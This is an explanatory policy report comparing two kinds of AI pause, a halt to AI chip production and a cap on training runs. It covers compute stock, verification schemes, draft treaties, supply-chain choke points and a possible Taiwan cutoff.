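# Halting chip production or capping training runs: two kinds of AI pause compared

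## What each kind of pause stops and what it leaves running

An AI pause is an interruption, chosen or not, in the growth of what AI systems can do. One way to bring it about is to act on compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems, which comes from chips, data centres and electricity. A chip halt is any stop in the production of new AI chips that leaves the existing ones usable. A training cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated size, or all work that raises frontier capability, while chip factories carry on. ("Frontier" is the field's word for the most capable systems of the day.)

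Both measures would delay larger models. A chip halt would stop the supply of new machines, but developers could still use the existing ones however they like. Under a training cap, developers would keep getting more machines every quarter and could use them for anything except training runs above the cap.

### Three uses for the same chip

An AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a numerical strength, or weight. Training sends a vast number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and takes less compute. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights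 fixed, to answer requests or do work. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP.

Research experiments are the least visible use and, on the development side, the most expensive. Before a developer commits to a large run, its researchers train many smaller models to learn which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train some models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3% and 22.6%. The final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than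 a well-tuned final run does.

The same chips can do all three jobs because each job uses nearly the same arithmetic to pass numbers through layers of weights. The jobs also overlap. Reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards a model for good outputs, needs the model to produce those outputs first, so a good part of "training" is inference. A developer can therefore move much of its hardware between customers and research without buying anything. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025, after giving development the larger share in 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

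A minority of AI chips are specialised. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey, places the chipmaker Groq in fast-response inference and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, in general-purpose computing. For most of the world's hardware, though, a training cap has to separate permitted from forbidden work on identical machines, which a chip halt does not need to do.

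### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the AI chips in working data centres at a given date, measured by their combined computing power. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Chip output is the new production that adds to the stock each quarter or year.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The stock had tripled within the year, so roughly two thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments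 of one family alone, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies to Google, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, an eighth of the 16 million that were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter.

This growth comes partly from more chips and partly from better ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with about 1.65-fold from more chips and 1.35-fold from better performance. Actual growth in 2025 was faster. A chip halt stops both parts, because a better design adds no computing power until a factory makes it.

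Because chips are installed some time after they are sold, the installed stock would also keep growing for a while after a chip halt. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents already sold but not yet running would still have gone into data centres, increasing the installed stock by another 25 to 67%.

### Run size and effective compute

Two identities connect the chips to the models. The first gives the size of a training run:

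**run size = installed stock × share given to the run × duration**

Run size is in FLOP when the stock is in FLOP per second and the duration is in seconds. Chips never reach their rated speed, so the stock here is measured by the speed they deliver. Denain and Wu use the same quantities to convert FLOP into dollars, and assume that pre-training runs at 15 to 35% of rated speed.

The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some newer closed models may well have used more, but public data on them are thin. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 220,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 1.4% of the stock running at the end of 2025. A single run could therefore use a much larger share of the stock. Even the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of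 the world's operating total combined, across all their uses.

Developers have been using some of that room. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The periods do not match exactly, but most of the difference must come from developers using a larger share of total capacity for each of the largest training runs and training for longer.

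The second identity brings in research:

**effective compute = run size × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per FLOP, relative to a base year. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in the size of training runs, that would mean effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, a wide range because the rate of efficiency improvement is poorly known.

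OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. A cap set at the size of GPT-4.5's training run would have allowed it. According to Epoch AI, though, GPT-5 probably took more compute in total when experiments are included. Efficiency gains therefore depend partly on how many chips developers have.

### Which terms each pause freezes

A halt to chip production freezes only the stock of chips, and only once those already made have been installed. The share of the stock used for a single training run, the length of the run and algorithmic efficiency can all keep rising. But the share cannot exceed 100%, and a longer run delays the finished model, so runs must eventually stop growing. How soon depends on how much developers could still increase the share and the run length when production stopped.

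A FLOP limit caps the size of each training run, however many chips exist, but more chips would still allow more runs below the limit. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Some advocates want a stronger rule. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference. This would limit both the size of training runs and gains in algorithmic efficiency, at least inside the companies the rule covers. It might not stop people from having ideas that they test later.

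| | Chip halt | Training cap: FLOP limit on single runs | Training cap: stop on all capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | Levels off once delivered chips are in place | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| Largest run | Can grow through a larger share or a longer run | Stays at or below the limit | No new frontier runs |
| Small experiments | Continue, in competition with other uses | Continue, with more chips each year | Stop where they serve frontier capability |
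| Inference | Continues on a fixed stock | Continues and can expand | Continues and can take over the whole stock |
| Algorithmic research | Continues, with a fixed stock for tests | Continues, with tests only below the limit | Stops in the companies covered; theory may go on elsewhere |

The last row is the least certain. If new methods come mainly from experiments, a chip halt will eventually slow algorithmic research too. If the benefits of some methods appear only in very large runs, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests, a FLOP limit will hold back part of that research.

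### Causes and strengths

A chip halt can come about in three quite different ways. One is a supply shock, in which war, blockade or disaster stops production without anyone's agreement. This could happen because, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), every leading AI chip passes through the factories of one company, TSMC. Nobody chooses when a supply shock starts, and it may destroy the factories needed to resume production.

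An embargo by one state stops chip shipments only to its target. United States export restrictions already do this in part. Nvidia's revenue forecast leaves out data-centre chip sales in China, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. China still makes its own chips and the world's stock keeps growing, so an embargo mainly affects who holds that stock. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China.

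Under a joint agreement, the states that host the factories would stop production together. This is the only version that could cover the whole world by design and leave the factories intact. It is also the only one that gives buyers notice, and therefore a reason to stockpile chips.

Training caps differ more in how strict they are than in what causes them. The level of a FLOP limit matters a great deal. AI Impacts points out that monitoring every run above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20, and that any fixed threshold gets harder to police as total compute grows. A stop on all capability work prevents progress through small experiments and better methods, but inspectors would then have to judge the purpose of a piece of work as well as its size.

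### Why the choice matters now

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for an industry-wide effort to slow AI development, and executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft voiced similar concerns. Chip shares fell the following Monday, but analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* expected a pause to slow the training of the next models while customers kept using the current ones, which is how a training cap would work.

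Chip production meanwhile sped up. On 15 October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly over 40% to 44% and kept its investment budget at $60 to 64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year before. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Slower training had not reduced such orders by that autumn, but a long enough slowdown might, and a training cap would then also cause a partial chip halt.

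A choice between the two pauses depends on which one slows capabilities more and for how long, which leaves the larger overhang, and which is easier to undo, whether governments decide to end it or one party decides to break it. Overhang is the extent to which leading developers could raise capabilities quickly once the rules let them. AI Impacts measures it by how much developers could scale up training compute, and calls a cap on training compute the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang. On this measure, a tenfold overhang means that the next run could be ten times the size of the last.

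## The case for capping training runs

People who want a training cap think the danger comes from models that do not exist yet. Millions of people use today's models, so developers know at least some of their faults, whereas a stronger model may have abilities that even its developer did not expect. They think governments should stop developers from training stronger models and leave nearly everything else alone, including existing chatbots and coding tools, AI in medicine and driving, and the factories that make the chips.

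The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for delaying AI that outperforms people at every mental task until someone knows how to make it safe. A model's goals come from an automated training process rather than from instructions developers write, and nobody can yet predict from its weights how the model will act in a new situation. Developers can correct a weak model after it misbehaves, but they would get no second attempt with a model strong enough to take control away from people.

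Training is therefore the stage to control, because a frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police everyone able to run it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they propose capping FLOP, which can be counted in advance. They compare this cap to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

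The same reasoning counts against relying on a chip halt alone. Scher and colleagues point out that even perfect control over new chips would leave the existing ones, which might already be enough to train a dangerous model.

### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not define this limit in FLOP. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but did not say who would verify it or how. If the laboratories did not act, governments were to impose the pause. Laboratories could keep using existing systems and working to make them safer. No leading laboratory paused in response.

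Later proposals supplied the missing parts. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe what they call a Compute Pause Button, with 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling. It would act in three places:

- in the chips, through hardware that refuses runs above the ceiling or stops working unless an authority renews its licence
- in the supply chain, through a global register of chips and identity checks on buyers
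- in law, through export controls, licences and production quotas.

Auditors would then go through supply records and computing logs. Smaller runs would stay legal. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware is not ready. The campaign group PauseAI is more optimistic about licensing through firmware, the control software built into a chip. Its *Building the Pause Button* suggests that this could be in place within a year.

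The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 is much stricter. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the run behind Grok 4. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the run uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. The limit is set low to leave a margin for better methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it.

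Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical tools. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would keep the chip register and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the ban to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, which could take decades.

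Other plans set the cap far higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The two with the highest thresholds, from Andrea Miotti and colleagues and from Anthony Aguirre, also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP. They would still let a licensed developer train a model somewhat larger than Grok 4, while the MIRI draft would prevent anyone from repeating most of the large runs of the past few years.

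### Pacing one country's laboratories

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project responded with four options that Washington could impose on American companies alone. The temporary pause on all frontier improvement is meant as a stopgap until one of the other three is ready:

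- Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. They publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, so they gain little by using it to get ahead of competitors.
- Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum, for example 1% a month.

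None of these has a FLOP ceiling. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies use their compute and their models, and customers would keep their services throughout. AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if governments run it well, but also the easiest for them to abuse, because it depends on assessors' judgement.

The 70% and 25% shares would leave 5% for work on capabilities, but the amount of compute in that 5% would grow as the total stock grew. OpenAI used about half of its compute for development in 2025, so a 5% share would be a tenfold cut. If its compute then grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's capacity has, that 5% would match the amount before the cut in about two years. The proposal lets regulators change the shares as they measure capabilities, and they would probably have to keep doing so for as long as chip production continued.

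A domestic cap also can't last long, because other countries would continue developing AI. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. Either is long enough to improve security and test some safety methods, but a pause of several years requires an international agreement.

### Finding and registering the chips

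Governments that agree on a cap will want proof that the others are keeping to it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what known chips are being used for.

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and, where available, serial numbers, and to bring it into a declared site. Countries would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the 16-chip threshold would affect almost no hobbyists. At an optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster could do runs that are unrestricted anyway but would struggle to do a forbidden one.

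Sales records would account for most AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and further work might reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need conspicuous cooling equipment, though that threshold comes from only one analysis of public data. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if its owner tried to hide it.

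How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. At 30% of rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days but take more than ten years to reach 10^27. Satellites and sales records could therefore contribute a lot to enforcing the higher caps. To enforce the MIRI cap, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites and would depend on whistleblowers, interviews, domestic police and intelligence agencies.

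New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC, the supply depends on three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Where they could not, the MIRI draft would halt production. It would also let the United States and China jointly limit annual chip production, so that no country could build up enough chips to quickly resume forbidden training. The draft therefore includes a chip halt as a fallback, even though its cap is meant to leave the chip industry running.

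### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors at declared sites would have cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the right to rerun a sample of jobs to check the owner's descriptions of them. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Some supporters think people can do most of this without new technology. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's AI companies, where they could read, but not change, messages, code and computing records. Companies already keep detailed logs of experiments, and many record their employees' screens. Inspectors could use these records to spot forbidden post-training or AI systems doing research on their own, neither of which shows up in a count of chips.

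Inspectors would see a rival's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would change little, because AI companies already leak so much and are so easy to spy on. A company whose lead depends on its methods may disagree. Inspecting known laboratories also reveals little about secret ones, so this plan still needs the chip register.

It is harder to show that chips declared for inference are not also training. In ordinary training, servers exchange huge amounts of data because each group of chips has to share its changes to the weights with the others, whereas inference mostly involves text going in and out. Inspectors could therefore disconnect the fast cables between server racks, or limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second, which is close to the least that today's text services need. They could also record requests and answers, then rerun some of the requests on the declared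 model and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to monitor each chip.

Reinforcement learning makes this much less reliable, because most of its computing is inference. A developer might be able to do that part on declared chips and the weight updates, which need far less compute, on a small hidden cluster. With today's training methods, inference checks would probably slow training substantially only if they met at least one of these thresholds:

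- The owner can prove that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory in use.
- Inspectors wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, too often for anyone to load and keep an undeclared model.
- Reruns are so exact that less than 0.01% of the output could be hiding something else.

These thresholds are rough estimates, and no known prototype met any of them when the estimates were made. Existing rerun methods left about 1% of the output unexplained, a hundred times too much. Better reruns and proofs of memory use look possible to build at short notice. Meeting one of the thresholds might hold training back for a year or more, until developers found methods that need less communication. They could find these much sooner if AI systems were doing the research.

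How much a cap disrupts today's services therefore depends on preparation. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start a domestic pause almost immediately, with auditors inside the companies. It warns that an unprepared pause between rival states might mean shutting down most AI chips for a while. Scher and colleagues expect developing secure controls inside chips to take another two to five years. Adding them to existing chips might then take one or two more years, if inspectors are already tracking those chips.

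### Better models without bigger runs

Developers can also improve models without a larger training run, by refining an existing model through post-training, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or connecting it to software tools. The European Union's AI Act adds duties above 10^25 FLOP of training, and a since-revoked American order required reports above 10^26. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no obligations on inference in either. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24, the MIRI limit, if the model can try many answers or reason at length.

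Scher and colleagues partly address this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. It covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement, including those whose weights anyone can download. Prompting and longer reasoning stay legal. In August 2025 they thought allowing these was acceptable because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much through inference alone.

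That assumption soon became outdated. By June 2026, one of them expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The longer governments wait, the more a cap has to control inference as well as training.

The nine-month rule from AI Futures Project is one way to do that, since it restricts which models can do research regardless of how much compute they use. Such rules seem unlikely to work between rival states. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Inference controls therefore look more useful for a government supervising its own companies than for a treaty between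 the United States and China.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also divide one large run among many small sites. The MIRI draft makes this illegal by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building or a fast connection, or work together on the same job. Detecting it is harder, because published training methods already let separate groups of chips exchange updates much less often with little loss in performance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make any fixed limit harder to enforce.

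Scher and colleagues would ban further research on distributed training and move nearly all AI chips into declared sites, leaving few elsewhere to link up. This could work well against a company, which has to buy its chips from someone and employs people who might report it. It would work less well against a government that hid some of its chips before the agreement began.

### A limit that weakens with time

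Better methods are the most serious problem for a long cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, small enough to train without oversight. A breakthrough could shorten that time.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that tests models on a broad set of tasks and lowers the limit when a model reaches an earlier standard with fewer FLOP. But each cut extends the rules to smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

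The alternative is to restrict the research itself. The MIRI draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support such a ban, though some are not ready to use. The list includes rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors in high-risk organisations and AI tools that screen code.

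A cap on training runs is weakest against small experiments. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a developer who wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people have the right skills. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

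A research ban takes away much of the cap's appeal. Besides limiting a handful of very large runs, governments would decide which training methods people may study, publish and teach, possibly with prison sentences for those who disobey. Scher and colleagues say they are not happy about this, but believe that a limit on FLOP alone would last only a few years. A government could therefore probably do without the research ban for a pause of six months or a year, but would need it for the decades-long pause that MIRI has in mind.

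## The case for stopping chip production

To enforce a training cap, inspectors have to find AI chips, which are small enough to fit in a suitcase, and work out what their owners are doing with them. Supporters of a chip halt would rather act earlier, at the factories. Only a few dozen factories in the world can make highly advanced chips. Each one costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a government could hardly hide one.

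Chips are hard to track once they leave the factory. Sales records show who owns most of them, but Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information, so governments could find more, though they would probably still miss some. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, armed forces may keep inspectors out of their data centres, and a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists these among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, and that a wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

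Supporters therefore think every month of production makes later limits harder to keep. In 2025 the installed stock grew by about 900,000 H100-equivalents a month. That would be enough for more than 55,000 clusters large enough to require registration under the MIRI draft, although most of the chips went to a few large companies.

Waiting may also make a halt politically harder. In the online post *We need a hardware moratorium now*, technology executive Knaan Harpaz (2026) argues that stopping AI in 2023 would have cost investors tens of billions of dollars. By early 2026, large American companies with medium or high exposure to AI were worth about $20 trillion. The comparison exaggerates how fast the cost is growing, because the first figure is money invested and the second is the value of whole companies, most of which would survive a halt. One reader replied that public concern about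 wages was growing too, which might make a halt easier.

### What a moratorium would forbid

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for stopping dangerous AI. Four would mainly control how people train and run AI, or deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. The fifth, the Chip Production Moratorium, would stop production of new AI chips worldwide.

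Barnett and colleagues at MIRI argue that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Forecasts at the time projected that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and Barnett and colleagues expected near-term progress to depend on that growth. Under a moratorium, states would have to check only that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips, which the researchers think rivals could easily do without each other's help. They think limits on existing chips and on research would be useful additions, but perhaps not necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

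That last claim now looks doubtful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. If he is right, a long chip halt would need a research ban, just as a long training cap would.

Barnett and colleagues also think one state could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility might push rivals to negotiate. They do not explain how a state would impose it alone. The United States probably has the most influence, because most of the key companies are in countries allied with it.

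Knaan Harpaz's proposal would use export controls on factory equipment and agreements with chipmakers to stop the production and sale of AI chips meant for data-centre training clusters. In practice, the ban would have to cover nearly all data-centre AI chips unless factories switched to inference-only designs.

His main argument is about models whose weights anyone can download. These catch up with the best closed models within a few months to a year and a half, and users can cheaply remove their safety training. In one case, researchers did this in under an hour for less than $2.50. Rules for the leading laboratories therefore achieve little once someone else can train and release an equally strong model. A chip halt would make that harder, because smaller developers need to buy or rent chips, while the leading laboratories already have theirs. It would also protect the leading laboratories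 from competition, which some people will see as a reason to oppose it.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, treats a chip halt as one part of a larger plan. Governments would halt production of AI chips, inspect the data centres that already have them and restrict research. Factories would keep making other chips. The supplement describes its ideas as first drafts.

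Such proposals are still unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of measures for international agreements. Two include limits on chip production, three include inspections of chip factories, and none includes both.

### Four narrow points in the supply chain

Production depends on one to three main suppliers at each of four points.

**EUV lithography.** Manufacturers print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that ASML's *Our products* describes as unique to the company. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, older machines are good enough for simple chips, but makers of the most complex chips need the latest EUV systems. An EUV machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inspectors could count new ones as they leave ASML.

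Logic chips do the arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's production of advanced ones. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes older and simpler chips, was 73% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12% of advanced production in 2025, or roughly 400,000 of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips in large numbers.

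AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips on top of one another so that it can supply data as fast as the processor uses it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%, so the market has become a little less dependent on one company.

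In **advanced packaging**, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which connects them through a very large number of short wires. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes packaging capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. This capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Almost all of the high-bandwidth memory and most of the packaging go into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers took more than 90% of both in 2025, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging at 80 to 85%, after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during the year. All these shares are estimates, because the companies do not publish the amounts.

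The choice of where to stop production affects how soon the supply of finished chips would end and who else would lose out:

| Where production stops | How inspectors could check | When the last AI chips would ship | Effect on other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Delivery records and visits to ASML | Much later, because factories keep the machines they have | Limits new capacity for all advanced chips |
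| Leading-edge logic | Satellite images and electricity use for a closed factory; on-site inspections for an open one | After about 16 weeks | Severe if whole factories close |
| High-bandwidth memory | Visits to three companies' plants, plus sales records | After 8 weeks or more | Small |
| Advanced packaging | Visits to TSMC's packaging plants, plus shipping records | After about 8 weeks | Small |

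The times come from Epoch AI's estimates of how long before shipment chipmakers use each component. Stocks of unused parts would lengthen them.

### Closing factories or inspecting them

Barnett and colleagues grade how ready the technology is for each task. Confirming that a chip factory has shut down and spotting the construction of a new one both get the highest grade, meaning that no technical hurdles remain. Inspecting a working factory to check that it makes only permitted designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips, gets the middle grade, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. Control mechanisms built into the chips get the lowest grade because they have no working prototypes.

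Closing TSMC's advanced factories would be the easiest halt to verify, because inspectors could confirm it from satellite images and electricity use. It would also do the most harm, since the world would lose most of its new processors for phones and laptops. Stopping only AI chips would do less harm, but inspectors would have to keep checking which chips the factories were making.

Stopping the memory and packaging lines looks like a better option. These lines mostly serve AI, so governments could shut them without stopping most other chip production, and inspectors would only have to confirm that they were idle. Chipmakers might respond by designing AI chips with ordinary memory and simpler packaging. These chips would be slower, but large numbers could still be useful, so inspectors would probably have to watch the logic factories as well. *If Anyone Builds It* considers it feasible to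 check that factories are making only chips not specialised for AI.

A secret chip factory is a smaller worry than a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can covertly make frontier AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complex, and expect this to remain true for some years. If better AI methods eventually made simpler chips dangerous, a covert factory would become more realistic, though it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Barnett mentions that a new manufacturing method might not need giant factories, but such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

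Stockpiling is a more immediate problem. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, just before new American export controls restricted such sales. Buyers would have the same reason to stock up if governments negotiated a chip halt in public. Governments could reduce stockpiling by limiting sales during negotiations, or by first stopping packaging, the step that connects memory stacks to a processor. Without that step, the stacks are of little use for today's leading AI chips.

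### A cutoff of Taiwan

A war or blockade could stop most AI chip production without any agreement. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that American security officials have privately warned executives at Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that China is making plans to retake Taiwan, and that even a blockade could cut off the island's chip exports.

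Jacobs cites a 2022 report from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, which forecast an 11% fall in US output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving. The forecast covers chips for every purpose and predates most of the AI boom. The industry was asking for subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to favor a high estimate. Even if the loss were much smaller, a Taiwan cutoff would still cost far more than a halt limited to AI chips.

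A blockade of Taiwan would at first cut off nearly all new AI chips. TSMC has begun making AI wafers for Nvidia in Arizona, but it had to send the first one back to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade would therefore stop the supply of finished chips even if the American factories kept working. It would also stop the supply sooner than an agreed halt at the logic factories, because chips already in production could not leave the island.

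Some production elsewhere would continue. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung together have more than 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also makes advanced logic chips. Intel, which the United States government partly owns, could take on some work, though moving a design to another manufacturer takes time. China would keep its own factories unless the war damaged them or cut off their supplies. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 5.9% of world contract chipmaking and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had 5.4%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. These shares include older chips, so they are only a rough guide to who could make AI chips. Knaan Harpaz puts China two to three generations behind in AI chips.

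American developers would have by far the largest stock of AI chips but would lose most of their new supply. China would start with much less but could add to it from its own factories. The American lead would probably shrink, though how fast would depend on how many good AI chips China could make during a war. Countries that had planned to build their own AI data centres would have to rent computing power from those that already had it.

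The stock of installed chips would level off as it would under a treaty, but no developer would have agreed to train less. Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to make even basic diplomacy impossible and to increase the pressure to build more advanced AI in the hope of a military advantage. Governments might take over chips that now serve customers and use them for training. A supply shock could then speed up AI development for a time, even with no new chips.

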